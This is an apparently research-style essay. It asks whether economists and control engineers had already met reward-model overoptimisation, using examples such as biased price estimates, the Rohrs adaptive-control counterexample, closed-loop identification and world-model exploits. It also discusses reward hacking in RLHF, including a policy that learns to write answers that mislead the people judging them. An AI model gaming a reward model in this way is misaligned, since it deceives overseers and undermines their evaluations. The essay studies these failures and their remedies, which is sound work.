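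This problem can give an estimate the wrong sign, as an invented example shows. A shop sells 100 − 10p items in normal weeks and 140 − 10p in busy weeks, where p is the price in pounds. A manager who can tell which weeks will be busy charges £5 in normal weeks and £7 in busy ones, and sells 50 and 70 items. Because sales are higher at the higher price, a model that doesn't account for busy weeks estimates that each extra pound raises sales by 10, when it actually lowers them by 10. If the shop followed this model, it would keep raising its prices without limit.

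Adding a random amount to each price fixes this. Suppose the manager tosses a coin every week to decide whether to raise or lower the price by £1. Normal weeks then bring 40 sales at £6 or 60 at £4, and busy weeks bring 60 at £8 or 80 at £6. Average sales are 50 after an increase and 70 after a cut. The toss changes the price by £2 between those two cases, so each extra pound lowers sales by 10, which is correct. The comparison works even though the model still omits busy weeks, because the toss is independent of whether a week is busy. Econometricians call a variable like the coin toss an instrument.

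Nambiar and colleagues built this correction into a pricing algorithm whose random price changes shrink over time, so that the seller learns the effect of price without giving up much revenue. In one simulation of 5,000 periods, estimates from two algorithms without the correction moved away from the right values as data accumulated and ended at the edge of the permitted range. The corrected estimates came close to the right values. The researchers also simulated customers using a demand model built from three years of sales at a chain of department stores. In these simulations, their algorithm earned 8% to 20% more revenue on average than algorithms that ignored the problem, but no real shop tested it.

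Randomisation corrects the estimated effect of price but not other errors in the model. If the model has the wrong shape, the total revenue lost relative to the true optimum can keep growing in proportion to time, whatever the seller does. Nambiar and colleagues therefore measured success against the best straight-line model.

### Where a search for high values did pick out errors

In the airline and pricing cases, the seller's forecasts came to agree with sales at the chosen decision, whereas in overoptimisation the predicted reward diverges from the true reward. Rawat's survey includes a pricing simulation that is much closer to overoptimisation, but the simulation uses machine learning methods.

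In this simulation, a shop has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods and chooses a whole-number price from 1 to 10 in each period. Several algorithms learned from records of 500 selling seasons, in which the shop had followed a sensible pricing rule with some random variation. They could not try new prices. One algorithm estimated the long-run value of every price in every situation, always chose the price with the highest estimate, and earned 24.7% of the best possible return. Imitating the shop's past prices earned 96.8%, and three methods that guarded against prices with little support in the records earned about 92%.

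Rawat explains the failure in the same terms that researchers use for reward models. The algorithm overestimated the value of some prices that were rare in the records, and taking the highest estimate selected those prices. Each estimate also relied on the estimated value of later choices, so the errors accumulated over 200 rounds of calculation. The failure occurred even though the customers' behaviour never changed and there were only ten prices to choose from.

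Econometrics, then, met part of this problem. Economists knew that a model can fit every observed choice and still mislead whoever acts on it, and people who set fares and prices knew that a wrong model can get worse when it is refitted to the results of decisions based on it. This happened even with the price model that had only one parameter. But none of these cases shows someone searching a fitted utility formula for its highest values and finding options it badly overrated. The precedents support a warning about acting on fitted models, but they are much weaker evidence that econometricians had already seen overoptimisation.

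## Did system identification meet this problem?

Economists tend to compare a few tax rates or prices, but control engineers often calculate the controller with the highest predicted performance under a fitted model. This optimisation can lead to a controller for which the model's predictions are badly wrong, even if the model has only one or two parameters.

### What the engineer fits and what the engineer wants

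Take an electric motor as the plant. Its input is a voltage and its output is a speed. A controller is a rule that sets the voltage. With feedback, the controller keeps measuring the speed and correcting it, and the simplest rule of this kind is

voltage = K × (target speed − measured speed).

The gain K determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If each volt eventually produces one unit of speed, the motor settles at K/(1 + K) of the target. That is half the target when K = 1 and 99% of it when K = 100.

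To choose K, the engineer needs a model of how the motor responds, so she applies varying voltages, records the speeds and fits a model to the data. Unlike a reward model, this model doesn't have to estimate what people want, because the engineer already knows that she wants the motor to reach the target quickly and stay there.

Proxy reward therefore corresponds to the performance that the model predicts for a controller, and true reward corresponds to the controller's performance on the real plant. Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, call the controller running with the model the designed loop and the controller running with the plant the achieved loop, and they judge a controller by the achieved loop. Sensors can measure achieved performance directly.

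According to Gevers's *Identification for Control* (2005), engineers usually kept modelling and controller design separate until the late 1980s. They fitted the best model they could, then designed a controller as if the model were the true plant.

### A good fit that leads to a bad controller

Brian Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005) gives an example of what can go wrong. The model is 1/(s + 1), which is engineers' notation for a system whose output covers 63% of the remaining distance to its final value every second. The true plant, 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), has an extra lag of a tenth of a second, which in a motor could be the time the current takes to build up.

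Without feedback, the model and the plant are hard to tell apart. One second after a constant voltage is switched on, the model has reached 63% of its final speed and the plant 59%. After three seconds the figures are 95% and 94%. The gap never exceeds 8% of the final speed.

The model predicts that, with feedback and a gain of 100, the motor will get within 2% of its final speed in 0.04 seconds without overshooting. The real motor overshoots by 58% and oscillates for most of a second.

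Adding a third lag, which is not in Anderson's example, makes the failure worse. The plant is then 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)(0.01s + 1)). The third lag changes the response without feedback by less than 1% of the final speed, but it has a large effect at high gain.

| Gain | Predicted shortfall from target | Overshoot, plant with two lags | Overshoot, plant with three lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | none |
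| 10 | 9% | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 58% | 88% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 68% | unstable |

With three lags, the behaviour of the loop depends on the solutions of

0.001s³ + 0.111s² + 1.11s + 1 + K = 0.

By Routh's criterion, a standard stability test, the loop is stable only if 0.111 × 1.11 is greater than 0.001 × (1 + K), so K must be below about 122. In an oscillation of about five cycles per second, the three lags delay the motor's response by half a cycle. Each correction then takes effect after the error has reversed, and makes it larger. The model has only one lag, which never delays the response by more than a quarter of a cycle, so it predicts a stable loop at any gain.

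Under this model, a higher gain always gives a faster response and a smaller shortfall. An engineer who searched for the gain with the best predicted performance would therefore pick the highest one available. As the gain rose, predicted performance would keep improving, while real performance would first improve and then collapse. This is the pattern of overoptimisation, and it occurs here even though the engineer searches over only one number and the model fits ordinary data well.

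A model can also fit badly and still lead to a good controller. In an example from Gevers, the plant is 1/(s + 1) and the model is 1/s. Under a constant voltage, this model predicts the motor will speed up for ever. But with feedback of gain K, the model's response is K/(s + K) and the plant's is K/(s + 1 + K), which are almost identical when K is 100. A model's fit to ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to the controller it will produce, just as a reward model's held-out accuracy is to what happens when a policy is optimised against it.

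### The Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller continuously adjusts itself using the latest measurements. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved several adaptive algorithms stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew a limit on the plant's complexity. Rohrs objected in his MIT thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), that real plants always have some fast behaviour that the model omits, as well as disturbances that nobody can measure. He concluded that none of the algorithms he examined could be used with confidence, because they were very likely to become unstable.

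Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a simple case. The algorithm's design assumed a plant with a single lag, but the simulated plant also had a faster response:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller set the plant's input to c × target − k × output, and the algorithm adjusted c and k, starting with k = 0.65. By Routh's criterion, this plant becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17.

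In one simulation the target was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 was added to the output. The algorithm's rule then increases k at a rate equal to the square of the measured output. The measured output is roughly 3/(1 + 2k), so it shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero, and k keeps growing. By this calculation, k takes about 800 seconds to reach 17, while the measured output falls from 1.3 to 0.09. The controller therefore appears to improve until shortly before it fails. In the simulation, the output seemed to settle for a long time before the system became unstable.

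This resembles the search for the best gain in Anderson's example. If the plant had only one lag, more feedback would always reduce the effect of the disturbance, and the algorithm keeps adding feedback until the dynamics missing from the model matter. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time to failure.

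Oscillations could cause the failure more directly. The system became unstable when the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's response lags by half a cycle, but not when the target oscillated at 8 radians per second. A disturbance at 8 radians per second still made k drift until the system failed.

### What the counterexample proved

Control theorists argued about these results for years. Two of them, Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic, found errors in the original simulations, which the 1983 report corrected. The thesis had simulated disturbances of a few millionths, while those in the corrected simulations ranged from 0.1 to 3. The report still concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods.

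In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) narrowed the claim to the algorithms as published. They accepted the use of these algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, who blamed the data. With a constant target, the output of the simulated plant settles at 2 × (c × target − k × output), which equals the target whenever c = k + 0.5. Both k = 1, c = 1.5 and k = 20, c = 20.5 satisfy this, but the second pair makes the plant unstable. A constant target can therefore determine only the difference between c and k, and disturbances can push both settings up together until the loop fails.

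Åström summed up his remedy as "don't fit a model to bad data." He proposed a target that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both numbers. If the engineer can't choose the target, the controller can monitor how informative the data are, and add small test signals or stop adapting when the data aren't informative enough.

Rohrs and colleagues argued that informative signals help but do not solve the problem. The signals that had caused instability were informative enough by the usual measure. Signals also have to be concentrated at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. Even then, the system may tolerate very little modelling error.

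The two sides were close to agreement by then. In the same year, Åström wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) with Rohrs and Gunter Stein, a co-author of the original paper. A later paper, *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*, describes an adaptive method that stabilises the plant. The counterexample thus showed a serious flaw in the algorithms of its time, but not that every adaptive controller must fail.

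### Bursting

Uninformative data can also cause trouble when the model has the right form. Suppose a plant follows

next output = a × output + b × input,

where a and b are both 1. An adaptive controller estimates a and b and sets the input to −(a/b) × output, which would bring the next output to zero if the estimates were right. When this works well, the output and input both stay close to zero, and the measurements contain little except noise. The estimates can then drift.

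Suppose the estimates reach a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The controller now sets the input to −3 × output, so the next output is 1 − 3 = −2 times the last one. A deviation of 0.01 grows to more than 10 in ten steps. These large swings are very informative, so the estimates improve and the output settles. The data then become uninformative again, and the cycle, which engineers call bursting, can repeat.

Bursting has no close counterpart when the reward model is fixed, because its estimates can't drift. It is more relevant to reward models that developers keep retraining. If a successful policy writes only one kind of answer, comparisons of its answers contain little information about any other kind.

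### Fitting the model where the controller will use it

Engineers responded to these failures with a field called identification for control. Its main idea is that an approximate model should be accurate where errors would harm the controller's performance, and can be inaccurate elsewhere. Gevers cites an estimate of about 1,500 papers on the subject between 1991 and 2003.

A formula shows where errors do harm. Write G for the plant, M for the model and C for the controller, each of which has its own value at every frequency. The achieved response minus the designed response is

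(G − M) × C / ((1 + GC)(1 + MC)).

If GC and MC are both large, the denominator is much larger than the numerator and a modelling error has little effect. In the motor example with a gain of 100, a plant 50% stronger than the model at steady state would settle at 99.3% of the target instead of 99.0%. The danger is greatest where GC is close to −1, because the first factor in the denominator is then close to zero.

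This usually happens near the crossover frequency, where the controller and plant together neither amplify nor shrink a signal. For Anderson's two-lag plant with a gain of 100, the crossover frequency is about 31 radians per second. The model's response there is more than three times as large as the plant's, and its delay is about half as long. *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2001) advises making the model very accurate around crossover, even if its steady-state error is huge.

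### Data from the loop itself

Engineers can get accuracy where it matters by collecting the data while a controller is running, which they call closed-loop identification. The fit then automatically gives more weight to errors at the frequencies where feedback magnifies them.

Gevers describes a simulated search for the highest gain that would keep a plant stable. The true limit was 2.2. In each of 100 runs, 1,000 measurements yielded a set of plausible models, and the chosen gain was the highest that kept all of them stable. The chosen gain averaged 1.36 when the data came from a plant without feedback and 2.04 when they came from a plant with a simple controller. The output's fluctuations were the same size in both cases.

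Robust control means choosing a controller that works for every plausible model. It follows the same principle as scoring an answer by the lowest score it gets from an ensemble of reward models, and both methods fail if all the models share an error. In this simulation the fitted models had exactly the right form, so the set of plausible models probably included the true plant.

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, proved a more general result. For several kinds of controller, the best data in theory come from running the ideal controller, but the engineer can't build that controller without knowing the plant. They therefore proposed that the engineer collect some data without feedback, use them to design a provisional controller, and run that controller while collecting the rest. With enough data,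 the final controller performs better on average than one designed entirely from data without feedback.

In simulations with 1,000 measurements, controllers designed from data collected without feedback fell short of the ideal controller by 14 times as much as those designed from data collected under the ideal controller. With weaker test signals, the ratio was 74. Part of this advantage came from the larger inputs the plant received in the closed-loop runs, but with equal input power, closed-loop data still improved performance by more than 50%. The two-stage method did almost as well as the ideal experiment for most ways of dividing the data.

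These results have two limits. The proof assumes that the true plant belongs to the class of models being fitted, so it does not cover the missing lags in Anderson's example or the Rohrs counterexample. The reported averages exclude runs in which the provisional controller made the plant unstable, which happened when the first stage was too short to produce a decent model.

Zang and colleagues designed a method for plants that no model in the class can match. They run each controller on the real plant, compare the measured signals with those the model predicts, and make the next controller more cautious at frequencies where the two differ. An ensemble lacks this check against the plant because it compares models only with one another.

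Repeating these steps doesn't guarantee the best controller. Gevers (2001) reports that most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and that performance typically got worse because engineers continued past them.

Retraining a reward model on the current policy's outputs follows the same reasoning as closed-loop identification. Engineers have more trustworthy data, however. Sensor readings may be noisy, but a plant can't learn to produce misleading ones the way a policy can learn to write answers that mislead the people comparing them.

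### Small steps, and tuning without a model

A new controller can destabilise a plant before anyone has data on how the two behave together. In *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, Anderson and Gevers propose using the Vinnicombe metric to limit each change of controller. The metric measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two controllers can behave in a feedback loop. If the current loop has a stability margin of m, every controller within a distance of less than m from the current one will also stabilise the plant.

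For two gains K₁ and K₂, the distance is

|K₁ − K₂| / √((1 + K₁²)(1 + K₂²)).

For the three-lag motor with a gain of 10, the margin is about 0.066. The rule therefore allows the engineer to raise the gain to about 29, but not to 100, which is 0.09 away and so outside the margin. The rule is cautious here, since a gain of 100 would in fact be stable, though it would overshoot by 88%. At 29, the engineer can estimate the margin again from new data before raising the gain further.

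Limiting the KL divergence also keeps a policy close to one that developers have already tested. An engineer can use the stability margin to judge how large a step is safe, provided that she can estimate the margin accurately from the running plant, but developers have no comparable way to judge how many nats a policy can move before the reward model's errors dominate its scores.

Some engineers stopped using a fitted model. Gevers describes iterative feedback tuning, which uses experiments on the running plant to estimate how a small change in each controller setting would affect performance. Each round needs at most three experiments, two of which consist of recording normal operation. The chemical company Solvay used the method on industrial controllers that were already running. After two to six rounds, the variance of the controlled quantity had typically fallen by between 25% (for a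 flow in an evaporator) and 87% (for a temperature in a distillation column).

This removes the fitted model whose errors a search could exploit, but it requires measuring true performance in every round. Solvay could measure it with sensors and had only a few settings to adjust. A policy has billions of parameters, and its developers would need reliable human judgements of its answers throughout training.

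## What protected low-dimensional parametric models, and where did the protection end?

Economists and control engineers often acted on wrong models, but their searches seldom found anything as badly overrated as the gibberish that outscored GPT-5. This might be because their models had few parameters, they fixed the form of the equations in advance, they chose among few decisions, they soon saw the true outcome, and an analyst could reject absurd answers.

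Econometrics and control theory have both since started to use neural networks, which gives a natural experiment. If searches began to find options that the models badly overrated once networks came into use, something about the older models had probably been preventing it. The experiment is imperfect because people who adopted networks often took on harder problems and larger searches at the same time.

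### Few parameters

An economist with a linear model can calculate how much chance errors may shift a prediction before acting on it. Suppose the estimated effect of price on utility has a standard error of 0.05, which is the typical size of the chance error in that coefficient. An error of this size shifts predicted utility by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 at a price of 10, and by 1.0 at a price of 20. The economist can calculate the second figure even if nobody in the data paid 20.

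With several attributes, the calculation is

standard error of the prediction = √(xᵀ V x),

where x lists the attributes of an option and V is the estimated covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each coefficient is and how the errors go together. Take a journey that costs 10 and lasts 50 minutes, and suppose the coefficient on minutes has a standard error of 0.004. Price then contributes 0.5 and time contributes 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the total is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.54.

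Having few parameters also limits how much a search can gain from chance errors. If the attributes are scaled so that the vector x never has a length above 1, no option's error can exceed the length of the vector of coefficient errors. That length is about s√k for k coefficients with independent errors of standard error s. With s = 0.05 and five coefficients, the limit is about 0.11, however many options the search covers. With 12,288 coefficients, as in the last layer of a reward model built on GPT-3, the same standard error gives a limit of about 5.5.

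All of this protects against the sampling error that comes from having data on only some people, but not against a wrong formula. That is why Anderson's model of a motor, the demand line with one adjustable number and the straight line fitted to answer lengths all failed despite having very few parameters.

A simple formula tends to be wrong over a wide range, which makes its errors easier to find. The line fitted to answer lengths overrates 700-word answers as well as 800-word ones, so a developer who asked people to judge a few long answers would notice the error. A network with billions of parameters can be badly wrong about one odd string while being accurate on almost all other inputs.

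### Imposed shapes

In a logit model of travel, a single negative coefficient on cost makes predicted demand fall as cost rises at every price, including those nobody has paid. An ordinary neural network does not guarantee this.

Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, fitted networks to a survey in which about 2,000 people in Singapore chose between driving, public transport and three other ways to travel. They trained the same network 100 times on the same data, and on average it predicted choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a logit model. But three of the networks, with accuracies of 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%, produced very different demand curves. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, the probability rose steeply once the cost passed $25, where the survey had little data.

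Averaging the 100 networks left only a slight rise above $25. But the average also predicted that fewer people would take public transport as driving became more expensive, which makes little sense because the two are substitutes. As with ensembles of reward models, averaging removed the errors that varied between networks but not those they shared.

Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, measured how much worse the problem becomes outside the data. They used 10,000 trips from a London survey and 10,000 from a Chicago one. In one test they held out a random fifth, and in another the most expensive fifth. They also trained networks with a penalty whenever an option's utility rose with its own cost. The table shows how often predicted demand fell as cost rose.

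| Test trips | Logit | Network | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, random | 99.3% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| London, most expensive | 98.0% | 18.5% | 97.9% |
| Chicago, random | 99.8% | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| Chicago, most expensive | 98.4% | 31.7% | 92.3% |

Almost flat demand counts as a failure here, which explains why the logit falls short of 100%. Most of the ordinary network's failures were worse than almost flat demand. On London's expensive trips, its predicted demand rose with cost in about 79% of cases. A transport agency that used this network to find the fare that would attract the most passengers might have raised fares as a result.

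The logit's imposed shape ruled out getting the direction wrong, but it did not prevent other errors. On the expensive Chicago trips, the logit predicted 72.2% of choices correctly, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary network.

A model can predict that demand falls as the price rises and still have no sensible optimum. Suppose a fitted model predicts sales of 100/√price. Predicted revenue is then 100 × √price, which rises without limit, so a seller who trusted the model would keep raising the price. At a price of 4, the model predicts 50 sales and revenue of 200. At a price of 10,000, it predicts one sale and revenue of 10,000.

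Economists now impose shapes on neural networks as well. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) describes doing this with a training penalty, limits on the network's weights, or a design that fixes the direction of the effect. *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (2026) trains a network on more than a billion rows of sales data, with a built-in constraint that demand falls as price rises. The protection from an imposed shape therefore does not depend on having few parameters.

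Developers of reward models have much less prior knowledge to build into their models than economists do. An economist knows that a higher price should reduce demand, but few features of a text improve or worsen it in every case. Added length, for example, improves some texts and worsens others.

### Few decisions to search over

A shorter list of options reduces the effect of chance errors, but less than one might expect. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show how the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options, N. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the model overrates its first choice by at most 2σ√(log N) on average. When all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the average overestimate is about 1.5σ for ten options and 4.9σ for a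 million, so it roughly triples when the list becomes 100,000 times as long.

Rare, large errors are more likely to determine which candidate is chosen when there are more candidates, as in best-of-n sampling. If a model badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, the chance that it ranks such a candidate first can be 0.1% with ten candidates and almost 100% with 100,000. An economist who compares a few tax rates is unlikely to encounter such an error, even if the model contains many.

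Control engineers lost this protection when they moved from choosing a few settings to searching over long sequences of actions. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a video game where the player dodges fireballs. They trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, but these didn't work in the real game.

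They made such tricks harder to find by raising the "temperature", which controls how random the imitation is. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controller with the best predicted performance did no better than chance. That row is weaker evidence of exploitation than the tricks in the early experiments, because at the lowest temperature the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, so a controller doesn't need to be large to find exploits.

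The number of possible decisions alone does not predict failure. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) fitted networks to fixed records of past designs in seven tasks, then changed the designs step by step to raise the predicted score. For a robot body described by 60 numbers, the search reached a true score of 0.293, well below the best recorded design's 0.565. For DNA sequences of 50 letters, of which there are about 10^30, it reached 0.695, above the best recorded score of 0.593.

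Two features of the test favoured the search. Each method submitted 128 designs, and only the best one counted. In the DNA task, the "true" score also came from a neural network, so the experiment could miss errors that the two networks shared. Experiments with gold reward models can miss shared errors in the same way.

Trabucco and colleagues' remedy resembles adversarial training for reward models. While training the network, they search it for designs with high predictions, lower its predictions for those designs and raise them for recorded ones. Averaged across all seven tasks, their method scored 0.985, compared with 0.750 for searching one ordinary network and 0.852 for searching an ensemble's average. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) still identifies the mismatch between recorded designs and nearly optimal ones as the main source of error in such searches.

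### True outcomes soon after each decision

A shop sees its sales within days, and an engineer's sensors respond within milliseconds. According to Trabucco and colleagues, earlier design methods often relied on similar feedback, using regular new measurements to stop errors in the fitted model from misleading the search. A search that uses only a fixed set of records lacks this safeguard.

Quick feedback helps only if it reveals the error. The airline in the spiral-down example saw its sales after every flight, but those sales did not show how many travellers would have paid the full fare. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, found a similar limit in control. They trained networks to predict how five simulated bodies move, then used a planner to search for actions with high predicted reward. The planner received the body's true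 position and replanned 50 to 100 times a second.

In four of the tasks, a planner using the learned network did almost as well as one with a perfect simulator. In one of these, which was to catch a ball on a string in a cup, the planner sometimes tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The network predicted collisions correctly for ordinary sequences of actions, but the planner found sequences for which its predictions were wrong. In the fifth task, a humanoid had to stand up. The planner chose actions that the network predicted would make the humanoid float in mid-air, and it failed at the real task. New measurements corrected the starting point of each plan but not the network's errors.

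Prediction error on test data was a poor guide to which network would work best for planning. When Lutter and colleagues trained networks to predict further ahead, the error kept falling, but beyond a certain point the planner did worse. They also point out that engineers doing system identification try to collect data from most of a plant's states. Agents that learn their own models mostly collect data near behaviour that already earns high rewards. Some of the protection in older control work may therefore have come from data that covered more of the plant's states.

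More recent work has not removed the problem. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that even modest shifts away from the training data substantially reduce planning performance. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) penalise plans when several networks disagree about their value, but planning further ahead or refining plans for longer still made results worse in some tasks. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the network on corrected versions of the sequences the planner proposes, which is the same principle as closed-loop identification.

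If measurements are expensive, it makes sense to measure the options that a search selects. Ma and Zhao propose drawing a pool of candidates, measuring only the one the model scores highest, and repeating this many times. If 299 top-scoring candidates in a row meet their predictions, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such candidates fail to, whatever the size of the pool. For pools of 10,000, getting the same guarantee by testing random candidates could take on the order of a million measurements.

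They tried such audits on design tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. The audit results had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with how well the search performed. R², a standard measure of a model's fit, had a correlation as low as 0.33 with the search's losses. An audit applies only to one trained model and one source of candidates, so the developer must repeat it after retraining either the model or the policy that supplies the candidates.

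### An analyst who rejects absurd answers

If a logit model estimates that people prefer paying more, an analyst can see at once that the sign is wrong. Feng and colleagues say analysts normally change the formula or look for a fault in the data until the signs are as expected. Published models have therefore already passed this check. Economists may have met more bad fits than their literature records, because they discarded those models before anyone acted on them.

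The filter works because one coefficient controls the whole demand curve. Wang and colleagues note that even a simple network can have thousands of parameters, so they examined its predictions instead. They varied the cost of driving, held the other inputs at their averages, and found the rising curves. But the survey had 25 inputs, and a curve for an average traveller can look sensible while the predictions for other travellers are absurd. A reward model's input is a whole text, and nobody can plot its score against every way a text might change.

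Some errors also look reasonable. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe an "optimization illusion" in the design of tiny coils for radio chips. A neural network with good held-out accuracy predicts that a coil found by a search will meet its target, but a full physical simulation shows that it misses. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated performance curves have similar shapes, but the predicted peak is slightly out of place. An expert who saw only the predicted curve would have no reason to reject it.

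Designers can limit this risk by restricting the search and checking its results. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) excludes wing shapes that are too far from the 20 most similar designs in the data, then uses 60 external runs to test whether its limits were cautious enough. Such a check requires a reliable way to test a wing.

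Anyone who read the gibberish from the adversarial search would reject it immediately, just as an engineer would reject a floating humanoid. But readers are much less reliable at rejecting wrong answers that are persuasive, and developers can inspect only a small sample of the texts.

### An old problem at a new scale, or a new one?

The case for calling this a known problem is that the same mechanism appears in different fields. Ha and Schmidhuber explained in 2018 that a controller can find behaviour that looks good under a learned model but fails in reality, usually because it reaches situations far from the training data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) gives much the same account of failed designs. The remedies also match, since researchers in all these fields stay close to the data, penalise uncertainty, train on the errors that a search finds, or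 collect new measurements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalises part of the connection by proving that any exploitable world model has a counterpart in a hackable reward, although the reverse does not hold.

However, the examples with neural networks date from 2018 onwards, after Christiano and colleagues had trained agents against learned rewards in 2017, so these cases don't show that older fields had solved the problem before reward models existed. The general failure of optimising a wrong model appeared decades earlier, as in the adaptive controllers of the early 1980s.

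The case for calling the problem new rests on three features of reward models. A policy can search over all text, nobody can list the reward model's errors in advance, and nobody can measure the true reward both quickly and reliably. Protein designers face similar versions of the first two difficulties, since they search enormous sets of sequences with networks whose errors they can't list, but they can make a protein and measure it. Economists who simulate a new car tax face the third because they can't observe welfare directly, but they compare only a few tax rates.

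Unlike any of the older cases, RLHF for open-ended writing combines all three. The missing measurement matters most because many of the remedies need it. A developer could easily afford the roughly 300 judgements of selected answers that Ma and Zhao's audit would require, but the judges would have to recognise bad answers that a policy had learned to make convincing.
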